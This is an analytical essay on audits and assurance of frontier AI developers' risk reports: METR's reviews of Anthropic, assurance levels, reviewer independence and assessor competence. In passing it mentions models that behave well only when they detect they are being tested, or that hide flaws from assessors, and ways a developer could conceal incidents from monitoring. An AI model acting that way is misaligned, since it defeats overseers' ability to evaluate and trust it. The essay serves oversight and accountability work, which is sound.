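METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which METR itself assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. The pilot is closer to a direct engagement, whereas the October review is closer to an attestation engagement.

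### Is it reasonable or limited assurance?

The review did not provide reasonable assurance, because METR's doubts about the methods left too high a risk that its conclusion was wrong. A best guess, by contrast, is the answer the reviewer thinks most likely, whether the reviewer is 60 percent or 95 percent sure of it.

The gap between the two is widest when the unlikely answer is a disaster. Suppose a reviewer is 80 percent sure that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year, but thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is really 1 in 100. The best guess is 1 in 10,000. The overall chance, taking both possibilities into account, is

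$$0.8 \times 0.0001 + 0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.00208$$

or about 1 in 480, roughly 21 times the best guess. The reviewer could honestly publish the lower figure as a best guess. Nobody who had to act on the review should use it alone.

The case for limited assurance is stronger, because three specialists who read the internal report and broadly agree with its conclusion may well raise readers' confidence enough. But a practitioner who gives limited assurance needs evidence beyond the company's own report, since that report is what they are examining. METR also found several signs of a material problem and, within the terms of a lightweight review, did not investigate them further. An accountant giving limited assurance would have had to investigate further, or else qualify or disclaim the conclusion.

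So the review provides no assurance in the accountants' sense. It contains two opinions that accountants would report separately: that the risk is probably low, and that Anthropic's report does not show this adequately. If there were criteria for an adequate risk report, a practitioner could give a proper adverse conclusion on the second point without taking a view on the first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes both opinions in the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". "Affirms" is a little stronger than a best guess, and hurried readers will probably remember that half of the heading.

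METR had reached a similar split verdict in May 2026, when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's previous report (METR, 2026). The section argued that the risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research and development was very low. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations. A company can therefore be right about its risk without having shown it, and outsiders who see only "METR agrees" will not learn whether the company's report supported its conclusion.

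### The case for expert judgement

An informed critic could argue that an audit opinion is the wrong thing to want. An auditor cannot verify "the risk is low" in the way they verify a cash balance, because it is a forecast that rests on a chain of arguments. On this view, a board or government most needs to know which argument is weakest, but an audit opinion gives only one of a few standard answers. METR's statement that the low-risk conclusion rested mainly on limited capability is more useful for deciding what to do next year than a clean opinion would be.

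Setting criteria too early can also do harm. An auditor who had to check Anthropic against a list of required tests would report that the company ran them, while a good expert might object that a model could recognise all of them as tests. Platform audits in Europe went wrong partly in this way, when auditors confirmed that a setting or a document existed because that was what they could check.

I find this persuasive for the final judgement about risk and much less so for the facts underneath it.

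An auditor can sample records and give reasonable assurance on ordinary questions about controls, such as whether monitoring covered every internal use of a model or whether staff answered alerts within a day. The expert could then spend less time on whether the report's facts are true. ISAE 3000 lets a practitioner use the work of outside experts, so one engagement could include both the audit and the expert's review, as long as the assurance report made clear which statements carried assurance and which were judgement.

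When a review relies on expert judgement, readers have to trust the particular expert. With exact criteria, a second auditor can repeat the work and expose a bad first audit. But if two groups of experts read the same report and disagreed about the level of risk, an outsider would have no obvious way to decide between them.

### Closer access and independence

Anthropic was already replacing the arrangement that produced the October review. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors have, according to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. In September, Amodei had proposed that every frontier developer host outside evaluators in this way, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside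 banks.

Better access informed METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. After reviewing this material, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

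The terms on secrecy had changed too. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. In the companion assessment of how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Readers of that assessment know that evidence is missing and roughly where, but they have to rely on METR's account of what it contained.

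Reviewers with closer access to a developer find it harder to stay independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No", arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules that bind accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

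METR takes no payment for this work, as it explains in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access to models and free use of them. It therefore avoids the most common problem in auditing, a fee that depends on pleasing the client. But METR's work depends on access, which it could fear losing much as an auditor fears losing a fee. Its published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that this fear has not silenced it. METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it discloses any conflicts it cannot remove. Friendships are a subtler problem, because they may lead someone to read an ambiguous result more generously without realising it.

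METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, and the supervisor can order it to make changes, but METR can only publish its findings.

### The proposed AI assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, which give readers a way to compare a lightweight review with one by six people working on site at the company. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at higher levels the auditor takes less for granted and examines more of the company.

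| Level | Reliance on the company | What a reader could conclude | Feasible, as of January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy | Mainly something about one system, if the company's information was accurate | Yes, as the peak of existing practice |
| AAL-2 | Less, with more access to non-public information | Something about the risks of the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
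| AAL-3 | Less again, with fewer assumptions | A firmer conclusion about the whole company, though material deception remains possible | No |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can detect material deception | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | No |

Auditors would get more access at higher levels. Their access could include the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team might see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or an AI system might summarise material too sensitive to share directly.

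An invented example shows how an auditor's access affects resistance to deception. A developer's monitoring system has recorded 60 incidents in which a model misbehaved, but the developer gives the auditor a list of 50 that omits the ten worst. An auditor who samples only from the list will never discover the omission, however many incidents they examine. An auditor who can draw 15 incidents at random from the monitoring system and compare them with the list has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one that is missing. Neither auditor would notice if an engineer had deleted the ten from the system, or had run the model on computers the system does not monitor. An auditor at the top level would have to rule out both possibilities as well, which helps explain why Brundage and colleagues think that level needs more research.

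The AALs do not correspond to the accountants' two levels of assurance. Reasonable and limited assurance describe how sure the practitioner is of a stated conclusion, whatever its scope, while the AALs combine scope, access and trust in the company. In an AAL-1 audit, an auditor could give reasonable assurance on a narrow claim, such as the share of test requests that a filter blocked. An AAL-2 audit of a whole company might support only limited assurance, because the subject is so much larger. A useful report would state both the AAL and the level of assurance.

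AAL-4, the highest level, calls for more assurance than accountants offer. To "rule out" material deception by a company that controls its own computers would be a stronger claim than auditors make about a company's cash. AAL-4 may be better read as a research goal than as a service someone could buy.

METR's October review probably falls short of the best AAL-1 work, since the reviewers tested nothing and relied on the company's report. METR staff inside Anthropic could come closer to AAL-2, with more non-public information and a view of the organisation as well as its models. Several of the paper's authors work for bodies that assess AI, including METR and AIUC, and would benefit from demand for deeper audits, though they acknowledge that half of their scale is out of reach.

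### Who is competent to judge?

Trump told reporters at the signing that it is hard to find someone to "get into these models". Desai answers that the profession should set minimum qualifications for assessors and require them to disclose conflicts, use transparent methods and undergo independent quality checks. She argues that assurance firms have spent decades working out such rules for accounts, cybersecurity and privacy. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so it would gain if the accord's companies had to choose from accredited firms. Her argument does not depend on that interest, because a board that receives a favourable report from an unknown evaluator has little besides such rules to judge it by.

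The objection is that an accounting credential does not show whether its holder can judge a model. Accountants learn to weigh evidence, test controls and resist pressure from clients, but not how a model might behave well only because it has detected that it is being tested. In the platform audits, some large accounting firms disclaimed any assurance on how the algorithms worked. Desai concedes part of the objection. She writes that technical evaluators understand model behaviour and attacks, and assurance professionals understand governance and controls, but that neither background automatically qualifies anyone to assess every aspect of an AI system.

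METR's May review contains examples of both auditing skill and experience of AI research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model and had counted missing answers as "no". A careful auditor would have caught that by comparing the summary with the responses. METR also objected that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. An auditor without experience of AI research might have confirmed every figure in the survey without recognizing how unreliable the figures were as evidence.

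Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations without enough expertise should subcontract or form consortia. They also want tiered accreditation with separate endorsements for specialities, and a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. This is more sensible than a single licence, because a person could qualify to test security controls without claiming to understand a model's goals. The danger is that if governments required accreditation before anyone had written the technical requirements, firms already accredited for other work would qualify first, and groups like METR might not qualify at all.

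Assessors could also prove their competence directly. A developer or a public body could plant ten known flaws in a set of models and control records and count how many each candidate finds. An assessor who typically catches half of such flaws would have only about a 5 percent chance of finding eight or more, so a score that high would suggest greater skill. The test would apply equally to accountants and machine-learning researchers, though planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, especially if a model is hiding the real ones.
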